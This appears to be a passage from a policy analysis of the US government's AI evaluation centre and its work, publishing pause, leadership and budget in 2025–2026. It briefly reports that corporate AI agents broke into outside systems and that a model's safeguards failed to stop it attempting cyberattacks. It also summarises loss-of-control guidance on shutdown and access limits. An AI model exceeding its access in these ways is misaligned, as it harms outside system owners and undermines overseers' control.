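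The administration has asked Congress for $27 million for the centre for 2027. Most of the increase would pay for rapid tests of the newest models, evaluations of Chinese models and comparisons of AI progress in different countries. IFP estimates that everything the government has asked the centre to do would cost $84 million. So the centre will have to leave a lot undone, and its staff and political superiors must decide what comes first.

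### The work before and after the renaming

When Lutnick renamed the institute, he said that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". Its official goals also narrowed. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* says that the centre's national-security evaluations will focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. The centre must also assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign regulation that it considers burdensome to American companies.

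The table compares the main public work of the two periods, mostly from NIST's own list.

| | November 2023 to June 2025 | June 2025 to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements with developers | OpenAI and Anthropic | The same two, renegotiated, plus Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Published evaluations | American models, tested jointly with the British institute before release | Models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai |
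| Guidance and technical articles | Misuse risk, the hijacking of AI agents | Benchmark tests, statistics, monitoring after release, agents that exceed their instructions |
| International work | Hosting the first meeting of a network of AI safety institutes | Shared testing practices in the same network, now named after measurement, and opposition to foreign regulation |

The biggest change is that the published evaluations now cover Chinese models. The first, on DeepSeek's models, appeared in September 2025, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* followed after Moonshot AI released that model in November. These evaluations served a political purpose that the earlier ones did not, because they compared American models with Chinese rivals. They also contained useful information about misuse. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, which anyone could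 download, had cyber abilities similar to those of an American model released four months earlier. In a later joint test with the British institute, NIST found that the safeguards of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop it from attempting to develop cyberattacks.

The centre's publications are a poor guide to how it divided its time, however. In a May 2026 statement quoted by the Miami Herald, it said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. It had published only a handful, so most of its testing was out of public view even before any order to stop publishing. Its agreements with American developers allow tests before and after release, which suggests that work on American models continued.

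The centre's new official goals cover "malign foreign influence" but not bias or ordinary disinformation. A researcher who studies propaganda could therefore still find work there, but would apply the same skills much more narrowly, to propaganda from a foreign adversary's AI system.

Loss of control returned to the centre's published work in October 2026, when NIST published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) with the National Security Agency and CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure from cyberattacks. It sets out ten voluntary practices for companies whose agents take significant actions without being instructed to. This definition of loss of control excludes cases in which an attacker hijacks the agent, which separates it from misuse. The practices include restricting agents' access to networks, preparing ways to shut them down quickly, rehearsing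 the response and notifying the government of incidents.

The guidance on loss of control was more likely prompted by the series of incidents that summer in which companies' agents broke into outside systems than by a change in leadership. No new director had brought in this priority, and the centre's stated focus was still on cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. The recommendations draw heavily on cybersecurity, including the rule that a user should have only the access needed for a task. Two of the three agencies specialise in security, and their expertise may have influenced how the guidance deals with loss of control.

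### The order to stop publishing

In June 2026 the White House took more control over what the centre could publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to pause its public reports on models. The pause was to last while the government carried out an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June. A White House spokeswoman replied that the president's AI policy was "a whole-of-government effort" involving many agencies.

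The order directed the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop classified tests of models' cyber abilities, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026). Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let the centre keep publishing its findings where possible, because outside researchers benefited from them. According to Gizmodo, some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the centre already did.

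That month Lutnick also imposed export controls on Anthropic's most capable models, which led the company to take the models offline. Transformer reports that Fall's office seems to have tested the technology days earlier but had little influence on the decision. The controls lasted about two weeks. Mitchell later quoted Anthropic's statement that the centre's researchers had tested the company's safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". The public had to rely on Anthropic's description of the centre's findings if the centre could not publish them itself.

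*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News in November, reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two unnamed former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought closer contact with the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

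The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. It said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force, had commissioned his scientific advisers to write a report on risks and would ensure continued American leadership.

The centre released some work after the reported pause, so the claim that it had stopped publishing is too broad. It released its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, five weeks after reports of the pause, followed by its joint test of Kimi K3 and, in October, guidance on incidents. After the Associated Press story appeared, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on another draft, about measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not. Officials may have exempted Chinese models and general guidance from the pause, or the pause may have been shorter than the reports implied. The main gap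 in the public record is reports on American models.

### Turnover or political control

Political control explains the main changes better than turnover does. A new president took office in January 2025, Kelly left in February and Lutnick announced the new goals in June. Lutnick could announce what the centre would evaluate without anyone first hiring security specialists.

The events of 2026 also suggest that new directors did not each bring new priorities. Burns had no time to change anything, and the centre published evaluations of Chinese models under both Fall and Raman. Transformer's two unnamed sources said in July that the centre was still testing and researching frontier models, as it had since the Biden years, and Christiano was still head of AI safety at that time. Cooperation with the British institute lasted from 2024 to 2026, even though both organisations were renamed.

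This continuity is only moderate evidence that directors matter little. Three months is too short to plan a research programme, recruit people for it and publish the results. A director who stayed for five years might have far more effect. The lack of a permanent director may also have had an effect, since Raman has to run the whole of NIST as well. With a full-time director, the agency might have resisted the publishing order or had more say over the controls on Anthropic.

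Turnover may have mattered more in the White House than in the centre. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two architects of the administration's AI policy, were giving way to other officials that spring and summer. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who was concerned about what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to the financial system, gained influence. At about the same time, the government became more interested in testing. The change in officials could have caused that shift, but so could Mythos itself, which was much better at hacking than earlier models. The two causes are hard to separate because a dangerous new model also gives more influence to officials who already worry about cyberattacks.

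The technical staff's continuity may not last. Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026. He could hardly have done so while still testing the company's models for the government, so the centre seems to have lost its best-known alignment researcher shortly before it issued guidance on agents that exceed their instructions. Federal pay will make him hard to replace, and it will be harder still if the White House objects to people who have worked for Anthropic.
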